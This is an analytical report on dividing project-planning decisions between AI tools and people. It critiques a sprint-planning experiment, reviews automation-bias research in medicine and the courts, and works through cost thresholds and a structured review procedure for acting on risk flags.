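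The dates are hard to reconcile with this sequence. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the model's release date as 17 February 2026, and Caraeni and colleagues published in April, at most about ten weeks later. Three two-week sprints for the first two teams and then three more for the combined team would take 12 weeks. The sprints may have been shorter than described, or the agency may have used another model for part of the work. The experiment would fit into six weeks if all three teams worked at the same time, but then the results of the first two could not have shaped the third.

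Each team ran into its own set of problems, so the risk percentages have different denominators. The combined team had one more problem than the people-only team and predicted two more. If it had missed two more, its rate would have fallen to 73%, below the people-only team's 79%. Someone also had to decide what counted as a problem and whether a line in the plan had predicted it. A vague entry such as "integration issues" could match many problems. The percentages measure only the share of problems predicted, so a team loses nothing by listing risks that never occur.

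A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the planning method had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The p-values that Caraeni and colleagues report match one-sided tests, which count a difference in only one direction and so give a p-value about half that of a two-sided test. Researchers can justify a one-sided test if they commit to the direction before they see the data. A two-sided test of the difference in rework gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual limit.

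For the risks, a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the AI-only team against the people-only team and 0.65 for the combined team against the people-only team. The data therefore provide almost no evidence that the combined team found a larger share of risks than the people-only team. Even the 0.049 is too low, because the test treats the 25 problems as independent, but each team's problems came from one project and one set of plans.

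Caraeni and colleagues call the combined result "superadditive", meaning that people and AI together achieved more than the sum of their separate efforts. But simply merging two separate lists of problems could produce the same result. The AI-only plan missed 64% of its problems and the people-only plan missed 21%. If those misses are independent, both would miss about 13% (0.64 × 0.21), and a merged list would catch about 87%, as the combined team did. A second list is still useful, but the result can be explained without assuming that people and AI improved each other's thinking.

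### Missing review and poor review

The experiment measured what happened when nobody was assigned to review the plan. The AI-only team had no part in the planning, so the missed incompatibility was not a case of automation bias.

A reviewer can also miss what an AI plan leaves out, but the results from Vierra Digital cannot show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to give reviewers plans with known gaps and count how many of the gaps they miss.

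The combined team's good result is encouraging because its members saw an AI plan and apparently did not just accept it. However, they had a compulsory session on risks, and ordinary reviews may be less demanding. *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) surveyed ten project managers at a large software organisation and found that trustworthy use of AI depended mainly on their everyday judgement rather than on new formal practices.

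Caraeni and colleagues attribute their results to cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to reduce the mental effort of a task. They argue that teams build a shared understanding of the work by planning it, so a team that receives a finished plan is slower to adapt when the work changes. The recovery times fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure what each team understood.

Studies of programmers give some support to the idea that AI help can reduce people's understanding of their work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. A smaller study of 21 people found no major difference in comprehension. Neither study tested whether a team that understands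 less also recovers more slowly from a change of plan.

### The four-part division of tasks

Caraeni and colleagues use their results to divide sprint planning between AI and people, but the experiment supports some parts of this division better than others.

| Planning task | Who should do it | Support from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting the backlog, the list of work still to do | AI | Indirect: the combined team used an AI plan and did well |
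| Estimating effort | AI, with human review | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Assessing risks | People, who may use AI suggestions | The most direct: the AI-only plan caught far fewer problems |
| Resolving ambiguity about what to build | People | Weak: the AI-only team recovered slowly from one change |

The main difficulty is that the AI-only team handed over all four tasks at once, so its extra rework could have come from poor risk assessment, bad estimates or a misunderstanding of what the client wanted. The experiment therefore did not locate the "cognitive offloading threshold", the point at which delegating more to AI starts to harm performance, although Caraeni and colleagues say it did. Locating it would have required more teams that each delegated a different task, such as one that used AI only to estimate effort.

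Other research gives mixed support for letting AI estimate effort. In a 2024 experiment by Pavlič and colleagues, a commercial planning tool's estimates were only 16% accurate on average. Newer models do better. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on 16 software projects and found a moderate correlation between their estimates and the actual story points. The correlation improved when the models were first given five examples from the same project. Estimates like these can help a team rank tasks by size, but a reviewer will still need to correct many of them.

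Caraeni and colleagues expect the division of work between AI and people to change as models improve, and Scout, the model they used, has already been overtaken. Epoch AI ranked it fourth of the 160 models it tracked at Scout's release, and now ranks it joint 55th of 242. A current model might have spotted the incompatibility, but it would still miss a risk that isn't in any document, as Scout did.

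None of the four tasks is a decision to vary a contract, so the division does not cover whether the client should pay for a change in scope.

### Similar experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment, although Caraeni and colleagues call for larger samples from more organisations and types of project.

In the closest test with several teams, Pavlič and colleagues gave 13 teams of three computer science students eight requested features for a system that monitors the storage temperature of food. Six teams had to use an AI planning tool, GitLab Duo, and could not override the tasks it generated. The AI produced 43 tasks per team, compared with 26 for the teams that planned by hand. The teams that used the AI carried out 59% of their tasks, while the others carried out all of theirs.

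Some of the 41% that the teams left undone may have been useful. The AI lists included tests and documentation updates, which people tended to leave off their own lists and which a busy team might skip even when it needs them. All participants said they would prefer to combine AI with ordinary planning, but the experiment had no combined group to test whether that would work better.

Two experiments on a different kind of risk did compare ways of combining AI with group discussion. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and harms of AI products. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Experts also rated the AI-assisted teams' risks as more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates donated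 kidneys, teams with AI help listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, and the ratings were about the same. An unusual construction project may be more like the kidney system, because identifying its risks takes specialist knowledge.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a starting list of risks. Teams given an AI-generated list then identified an average of 21.1 risks each, compared with 15.6 for teams given a list from AI practitioners. Both groups found the same number of immediate consequences and differed only in the number of knock-on effects. This supports using AI suggestions to start a human discussion, as the combined team did. But both experiments counted and rated ideas, while Caraeni and colleagues checked which risks came true.

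That difference may also explain why AI alone did so much better in an earlier study of construction. Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024), in *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, asked 16 Finnish professionals and GPT-4 to write risk plans for the renovation of a health centre in Helsinki. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each plan gave GPT-4 an average of 8.6 out of 10 and the professionals 5.7. They praised the AI's broad coverage, but several found it too general. A plan can score well for listing the usual risks of a renovation and still miss one that would stop the work. The project was imaginary, so nobody could check the plans against real outcomes.

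*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against assuming that people do better with AI than without it. The researchers asked 34 students to find flawed requirements, such as vague or contradictory ones, in the specifications of two video games. Each student checked one specification with ChatGPT and the other without it. With ChatGPT, they scored about 8% lower at finding flaws and saved no time, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Broccia and colleagues suggest that the students may have relied on the AI instead of reading closely. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions, which matters for junior staff who might never learn to find risks themselves.

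The order of work may explain part of the difference between these results and those at Vierra Digital. The students could consult the AI while they were still looking for flaws, and Broccia and colleagues recommend that people inspect the document before bringing in AI. The participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops also preferred to develop their own ideas first, and one of them noticed that the team became "less critical" of the AI when time was short. Vierra Digital's combined method, by contrast, put the AI plan before the human session. An agency could test whether the order matters by having half its teams write down their own risks before they open the AI's list.

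## Experiments in other fields on whether reviewers correct a wrong score

No published experiment appears to have given project managers wrong risk flags and counted how many they caught. Controlled evidence on any use of AI in projects is scarce. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, the paper on the Vierra Digital experiment, cites a review which found that studies of AI in sprint planning had neglected the quality of the work that followed. The best tests of reviewers therefore come from medicine, recruitment, banking and the courts. In these tests, trained professionals often followed wrong advice from AI, and many also rejected advice that would have helped them. A few changes to how people review AI advice have reduced these errors, but none has eliminated them.

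### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, wrong advice from a chatbot lowered doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

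Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. Automation bias explains only part of that gap, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. A doctor who spotted an error and solved the case alone would still tend to score lower than one who was shown the right answer. A third group without AI would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

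*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced a much larger drop. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

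Real systems may do less harm if they make fewer errors. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI model that was wrong in only 120 of them. In 12 readings, the pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong prediction. That is one in ten of the model's errors but only 0.2% of all readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. The bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but the study had few cases of it and could have missed an effect. Time pressure did seem to pull people further towards the wrong answer.

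The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked in their own field than when online workers judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Project managers are closer to the experts, but the Pakistani doctors were also working in their own field.

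Project flags are wrong far more often than the lung model was. In the earlier example of 500 projects, 45 of the 85 flags were false. Even if reviewers followed only a tenth of the false flags, they would act on four or five of them. Seeing so many false flags might make reviewers more sceptical, but they could then start to dismiss the 40 true flags too.

### People with AI against the better of the two

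Counting the errors that people catch is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects every score will catch all the wrong ones. A fuller test compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, where most people score within 10 points of the average, that would be 2.3 points.

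People and the AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, and its AI was 73% accurate on both of the tasks described below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
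| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have done better to accept every AI answer on the hotel reviews, but they improved on the AI by 17 points on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and analysed. They report that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, so the shortfall is less certain than the gain. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

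The relevant comparison depends on whether an organisation may let software make the decision. A US agency cannot let software sign a contract modification, so it needs to know whether its contracting officer decides better with a score than without one. Both analyses suggest that AI usually helps in that situation. An agency choosing which projects to review first could let the software decide, so it should also test the software alone.

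Nobody has established whether forecasting overruns is more like spotting fake hotel reviews or identifying birds. Statistical formulas have often matched or beaten experts at prediction, which suggests it is more like spotting fake reviews. But project reviewers can phone the contractor, whereas the people judging hotel reviews had little information beyond the text.

### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

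If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, a rule that makes them check it may do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

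Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The policies that call for "meaningful" review do not define it, and the measures they suggest, such as explaining the algorithm to its users, have performed poorly in experiments.

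Expecting reviewers to correct a wrong score may also be unreasonable. A government usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that human review weakens the case for fixing or rejecting a bad algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, so it has to be accurate enough to justify them. Green says the court should have examined the score more closely.

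Human review can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who check its output. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed a poor investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the police leadership and the suppliers mainly responsible because they chose to use the system. A construction company could similarly buy an unreliable model, make project managers sign off on every flag, and blame a manager when a false flag leads to cancelled work.

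Green does not propose removing the reviewers. The remedy is "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, and otherwise weigh how trustworthy the algorithm is against how much discretion the decision needs.
2. If people are to review the outputs, the agency tests whether they can. It starts with laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeats them with the officials who would do the job.
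3. The public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether to approve the algorithm.
4. The agency keeps monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by recording when they override it.

TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from a data-protection regulator, lists the belief that "systems combining human and machine work better" among the wrong assumptions about oversight. A company has no elected body to approve its project software, but its board could ask for the same evidence before making anyone responsible for reviewing the flags.

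### What reviewers know that a model does not

Human review can still be useful despite Green's evidence, because some reviewers have information that the model lacks. Green acknowledges one such case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse. An evaluation found that staff had overridden many of the algorithm's errors. A project reviewer may similarly know of an advance payment that explains a red flag for overspending.

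Most early studies of risk scores in courts had to rely on existing records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) instead reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly chose the hearings in which a judge saw a score. The score came with a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person without payment. In the 943 hearings without the score, the judge's decision differed from what it would have recommended 30% of the time. In the 948 hearings with the score, the decision differed from the recommendation about a quarter of the time.

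Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge was right to resist it. Still, a score that does not improve decisions is hard to justify, and Green wants agencies to find this kind of problem before they adopt one. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

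People with extra information do not always use it well. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research in which people with private information weighed AI advice naively. For example, a manager who has heard that the landlord wants to delay a lease might not consider whether the software already has the new date. If it does, lowering the forecast again would count the same bad news twice.

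### Do people trust algorithms more than experts?

Research findings are mixed on whether people trust algorithms over human experts even when the algorithm is less accurate. Two pieces of guidance for project managers, APM's *Cognitive security* and *The AI confidence trap*, say that research "consistently shows" that people do, but neither cites a study for this.

In some experiments, people were more likely to follow the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person (algorithm appreciation). In others, they were less likely to (algorithm aversion), especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject, which would include many project reviewers.

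An experiment for the European Commission found that professionals made too little use of AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and could earn more if the chosen applicant had done better at adding numbers or repaying money. Some chose without AI, while others saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both.

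Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the AI that ignored gender and nationality than the one that favoured men and Germans. Although they made little use of the AI's advice, the biased AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

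The medical trials do not support APM's wording either. They show that doctors follow wrong recommendations, but they did not test whether doctors would follow the same recommendations from a human expert. APM's own survey found that 54% of project professionals who use AI are comfortable using it to make decisions and 2% are uncomfortable. That is a reason to test their judgement, but it does not show that they trust AI more than an expert.

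Trusting AI too much and trusting it too little may also need separate remedies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, found that reducing the first (automation bias) does not automatically reduce the second (algorithm aversion). A company that wrongly assumes its managers trust AI too much might add warnings to the screen when the managers are actually ignoring good flags.

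### Remedies that researchers have tested

Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they first had to make a preliminary decision without it. This is harder to arrange for project flags, because reviewers who receive only flagged projects already know that the model flagged them. An organisation could mix in some unflagged projects and reveal the flags only after reviewers have written down their own forecasts, though this would take more time than reviewing the flagged projects alone.

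Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing uncertainty in a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic-light confidence rating for each case, averaged from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the effect could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

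The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light depends on the models making different mistakes. Three project models that all use the same misfiled invoice might produce the same false flag, and the light would then make a reviewer more confident in it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that automation bias did less harm when uncertain predictions were hidden, but clinicians missed more of the cases they should have caught. A project manager might similarly take a missing score to mean that a project is safe, so it would be better to label the project "not assessed".

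Evidence conflicts on whether explanations help reviewers. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, and Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. But the 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. In a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors corrected more errors when the AI explained its reasoning. This may be because a doctor can check a written argument against the scan but can do little with a list of numerical weights. An explanation of a project flag would probably be most useful if it pointed to a particular invoice or date that the reviewer could look up.

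In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The participants were online workers, but busy managers might react the same way to a form that requires a written reason only for rejecting a flag. Requiring a reason of similar length for accepting a flag would remove the incentive to accept it just to save effort.

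**Accountability.** In the same experiment, paying people for accurate work had no consistent effect. A bonus is only a rough substitute for having to defend a decision to a supervisor, so this does not show that accountability is ineffective. Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the factors that affect automation bias. Green recommends testing rules that require a supervisor to approve overrides, but such rules could make people even less willing to reject a wrong score.

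Both chatbot trials used planted errors to measure how well doctors reviewed advice, but neither tested whether planting errors in everyday work keeps people alert. Planted errors are still a useful check on reviewers. If an organisation planted 20 false flags in a year and a reviewer accepted six, the best estimate of that reviewer's error rate on false flags would be 30%, but the real rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Someone would have to withdraw each planted flag before it affected a real project.

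### What carries over to projects

The medical results apply most directly to flags that rest on a factual error. A reviewer can discover the same day that a lift invoice was filed under ventilation, much as a doctor can find a symptom that contradicts the AI's diagnosis. If a flag is based on correct data, nobody can know whether it is false until the project finishes. The error rates from medicine are therefore a poor guide to how often project reviewers will be wrong.

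Delay also makes it hard for reviewers to learn. Someone who reviews five flags a month and learns each outcome 18 months later will have judged 90 flags before finding out whether their first judgment was right. The professionals in the European Commission experiment complained that they got too little feedback to judge the AI's performance or their own. But feedback may not be enough. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

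Even when the outcome is known, it can be ambiguous. With NISTA's flags, for example, acting on a flag may prevent the problem. The Dane County researchers faced the same difficulty because they could not see how people held on bail would have behaved if released, so they randomised who saw the score.

An organisation with 500 projects could try this by showing reviewers the flags for a random half of them. If 10% of projects normally overrun, it would expect about 25 overruns in each half. If the flags helped managers prevent a fifth of those, there would be 20 overruns in one half and 25 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several organisations would have to pool their results, or one would have to run the test for years, to find out whether reviewing flags prevents overruns.

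## How the cases divide decisions between scores and people

Governments, contracts and professional rules divide decisions between scores and people in much the same way. A score can direct officials' attention or set how much of its own money an organisation keeps in reserve, but a person normally makes any decision that binds someone else. One reason is cost. A typical flag justifies paying for a review, but not for an expensive contract variation. A score with much higher confidence could justify that expense too, but the client would still need to know the cause of the problem and have the authority to change the contract.

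### The cases compared

| Case | What the score triggers | Who decides | May they ignore the score? | What they must record | Can they undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's project flags | Review by a head of department (amber) or a senior meeting (red) | The reviewing officials | They must review the project but can choose the response | No published requirement | Yes |
| NISTA's Early Warning System | Nothing fixed; perhaps an earlier review | NISTA and the department | Yes | No published requirement | Yes |
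| Scout | Questions for a review team | The review team | Yes | No reason needed for ignoring a question | Yes |
| UK cost uplifts | A higher cost estimate | A rule, which officials apply | No, but they can reduce the uplift as they prevent risks | Evidence for any reduction | Yes, by releasing the money |
| US defence supplier ratings | A duty to consider them before an award | The contracting officer | They can disagree with a rating but not skip it | No set form, but losing bidders can challenge the decision | Only by ending the contract |
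| NEC4 contract variation | Nothing by itself | The client's project manager | Yes, but they must answer the contractor's notices | Notices, quotation and assessment | Rarely; a wrong forecast is not enough |
| RICS standard | A written decision on reliability, or random checks of bulk outputs | A named surveyor | They can reject it, with reasons | Assumptions, concerns and conclusion | Yes, until someone acts on the advice |
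| EU rules on scoring people | Possibly a decision about someone's work | A manager, though the score itself may count as the decision | For high-risk tools, they must be able to from December 2027 | No written reason under Article 14 | Often not, once someone else has the job |

The cases differ most in what people must do with a score. Hong Kong's officials must look at a flagged project, US contracting officers must consider a rating, and British planners must put a percentage into their estimate. At NISTA, an early-warning flag has no fixed consequence, but a red rating, which a person gives, leads to deeper support. The budget rule also requires someone to decide how much risk of an overrun to accept. PolyU describes guidance that helps Hong Kong's planners choose a level of certainty when they use the uplift graphs.

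Record-keeping requirements do not increase with the amount of money at stake. A surveyor who relies on a flag about an £8 million heating budget must write down assumptions and concerns, while no published rule requires the Hong Kong officials who review projects worth billions to give written reasons. This is probably because requirements are strictest where an outsider can challenge the decision. A losing bidder can protest, a contractor can start a dispute and a client can sue its surveyor, but nobody appears to have a similar right to challenge the response to an amber flag.

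*PGI 204.76 -SUPPLIER PERFORMANCE RISK SYSTEM*, guidance that accompanies the older text of the defence rule, also lets officers use the US ratings after the award to assess "the risk of ongoing contractor performance". An officer could therefore watch a struggling supplier more closely, but could change the work only if the contract allowed it.

Two cases do not fit the pattern. An NEC4 contract can change without anyone deciding to change it, because a project manager fails to reply. A contractor that rejects every plasterer with a low score is deciding by score alone, even if a manager signs each rejection.

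The similarity between the cases is only weak evidence that they divide decisions well. Many of the rules on who may change a contract are older than the models, and no organisation appears to have tested a different division.

### When acting on a score pays

A council is building a swimming pool with a custom-made roof, and a model flags the project as likely to overrun. The model's flags have been right 47% of the time, as in the earlier example of 500 projects. For £300,000, the council could change the contract to use a standard roof, which would avoid a £500,000 loss if the project is in trouble. A review would cost £5,000. All figures are invented.

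Under the earlier cost rule, acting on the flag alone pays only if the probability of trouble times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of acting. Here the expected benefit is:

0.47 × £500,000 = £235,000

This is far more than a review costs but less than the variation costs. The council can therefore let software order a review of every flagged project, but it would lose £65,000 on average each time software ordered a variation. The variation breaks even at a probability of 60% (£300,000 ÷ £500,000).

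The £235,000 overstates the value of the review, though, because a review prevents nothing by itself. It lets the council buy the new roof only where it is needed. The table below assumes that the review separates true flags from false ones perfectly.

| Policy | Average loss avoided per flag | Average cost per flag | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Vary the contract every time | £235,000 | £300,000 | −£65,000 |
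| Review, then vary only if the flag is true | £235,000 | £146,000 | +£89,000 |

The £146,000 is £5,000 for the review plus 47% of the £300,000 variation. If all 85 flagged projects in the earlier example had these costs, varying every contract would lose £5.5 million, while perfect reviews would gain about £7.6 million.

Engineers use the same reasoning for bridges. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets the best warning threshold where the cost of an unnecessary response equals the expected cost of failure. A collapse usually costs far more than traffic disruption, so the method warns while the risk is still fairly low. The paper treats its threshold as specific to the costs it assumed, and a council would likewise need its own figures.

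Real reviewers make mistakes. If they confirm 80% of the true flags but also 20% of the false ones, the review is worth about £38,000 per flag instead of £89,000.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains two thresholds for the probability of disease, introduced by Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The council's equivalent thresholds depend on how good its reviewers are.

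| Quality of the review | Take no action below | Vary without a review above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.5% | 98% |
| Confirms 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones | 30% | 84% |

A council with weaker reviewers should therefore review a narrower range of flags, unless it can train the reviewers or give them more time. These thresholds are for a review that can lead only to the new roof or to no action. If a review might also find a cheaper remedy, it would be worth doing at lower probabilities.

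### What a 90% score would change

If the probability of trouble were 90%, the expected benefit would be £450,000, and the variation would gain £150,000 on average without any review. A perfect review would add £25,000 by avoiding unnecessary roofs, but an imperfect one could make the result worse. If the weaker reviewers rejected the flag, the chance of trouble would still be 69%, which is above the 60% needed to justify the variation. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (2017), a final test is useful only if its result could change the decision. By that standard, it would not be useful to have the weaker reviewers check only whether the flag was true.

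One good reason to still involve a person is that the calculation assumes a new roof would solve the problem. If half of the troubled projects were late because of water in the excavation, the expected benefit would fall to £225,000 and the variation would lose money again. To break even, the new roof has to fix the cause of the delay in at least two-thirds of troubled projects. At 90%, a reviewer should therefore spend less time on whether the project is in trouble and more on why.

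Some decisions require a person with the authority to make them, no matter how likely the model is to be right. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, for example, only a contracting officer may modify a US federal contract.

The calculation counts only the council's money and also leaves out the contractor's rights. The contractor may already have paid for half of the custom roof. An instruction to use a different roof could also leave the council paying for a delay the contractor caused, as with the late steel.

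The council would also need evidence that flags scored at 90% are right about nine times in ten. If it had seen only ten such flags and nine were right, the real rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, below the break-even point.

### Four groups of decisions

An organisation needs one written list of which decisions software may make. The Project Management Institute (PMI, 2026) points out that one team may rely heavily on automation while another in the same organisation requires strict human review. The list below sorts the steps on the earlier ladder of decisions into four groups. It is based on the cost rule and the practice in the cases, and nobody appears to have tested it.

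| Group | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Automatic | Looking closer; calling a meeting; ordering a review |
| Automatic with sampled checks | Revising a forecast; setting the opening reserve by a published rule |
| Approval by a named person | Releasing contingency within that person's limit; changing the working schedule within approved dates |
| Full structured review | Varying or terminating a contract; moving approved dates; releasing larger sums; deciding whether someone keeps or gets work |

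A flag should automatically trigger a closer look and a meeting, because these take little effort and commit nobody to anything further. But reviewers have limited time, and a department head with 50 amber projects might skim them all and miss the ones in real trouble. The remedy is to raise the threshold until reviewers can handle the number of flags. Asking a manager to approve each check would use up the time the flags are meant to save.

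Forecasts and opening reserves are suitable for sampled checks because there are many of them and the organisation can correct them later. Pullinger and Rowlands let surveyors check bulk outputs this way. However, other people may act on a forecast before anyone finds an error in it. If software wrongly added £2 million to the swimming pool's forecast, the council might cancel a library to pay for it. The council could reduce this risk by showing the model's forecast beside the manager's and sending any change above 5% to a named person. It would also have to keep sampling, because APM warns that suppliers do not always tell their clients when they update a model, and earlier checks are a poor guide to the updated version.

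One named person can approve a small release of contingency or a change of crews, since these use money and people that the organisation already controls, but that person's signature may mean very little. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a standard of "meaningful human involvement" for AI-assisted decisions that significantly affect individuals. According to APM, a board member who approves a recommendation without reviewing the evidence does not meet this standard. Most decisions about crews and contingency fall outside it, but an organisation could borrow the idea by asking the approver for a one-sentence reason that cites a fact from the project, such as "The roof maker has confirmed delivery on 4 May", rather than "I agree with the model".

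Variations and terminations need a full review because the other party has rights and the client may be unable to reverse the decision. The main argument against a full review is that the problem may get worse in the meantime. Suppose each week of delay reduces the loss the new roof can prevent by £20,000. At 47%, even a perfect review is not worth waiting for if it takes more than about nine weeks. At 90%, the council would do better to act at once if the review took more than about ten days. This is a strong argument for a short deadline, but a shorter review would still have to establish the cause and the authority to act.

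The review a decision needs depends more on its effect than on its name. For example, moving a crew on the client's instruction may be a contract variation, which would need the full review.

### A structured review, step by step

The table applies the review to the swimming pool and gives the basis for each step. No published trial appears to have tested the whole procedure on projects.

| Step | What happens at the swimming pool | Basis |
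|---|---|---|
| 1. Form an independent view | The reviewer writes down a probability of an overrun before seeing the score | Evidence: experiments in other fields |
| 2. Check the data | The reviewer compares the figures behind the flag with invoices and delivery dates | Reasoning, supported by cases such as the Navy's faulty price report |
| 3. Find the cause | The reviewer asks the roof maker about production and the site engineer about water | Reasoning; contracts also make payment depend on the cause |
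| 4. Consider the options | The reviewer compares the new roof with a night shift, a later opening and no change | Reasoning |
| 5. Decide | Someone with the authority to vary the contract accepts or rejects the proposal | Law and contract terms |
| 6. Record the reasons | That person writes a reason of similar length whether accepting or rejecting the flag | Partly evidence: people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more work |
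| 7. Set a deadline | The record names who will act, by when, and when someone will check the result | Reasoning |

The first step matters especially for project flags because these flags are forecasts. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, and the difficulty of prediction can increase the bias. The studies also differed in other ways, so they cannot show how much of the bias was due to prediction.

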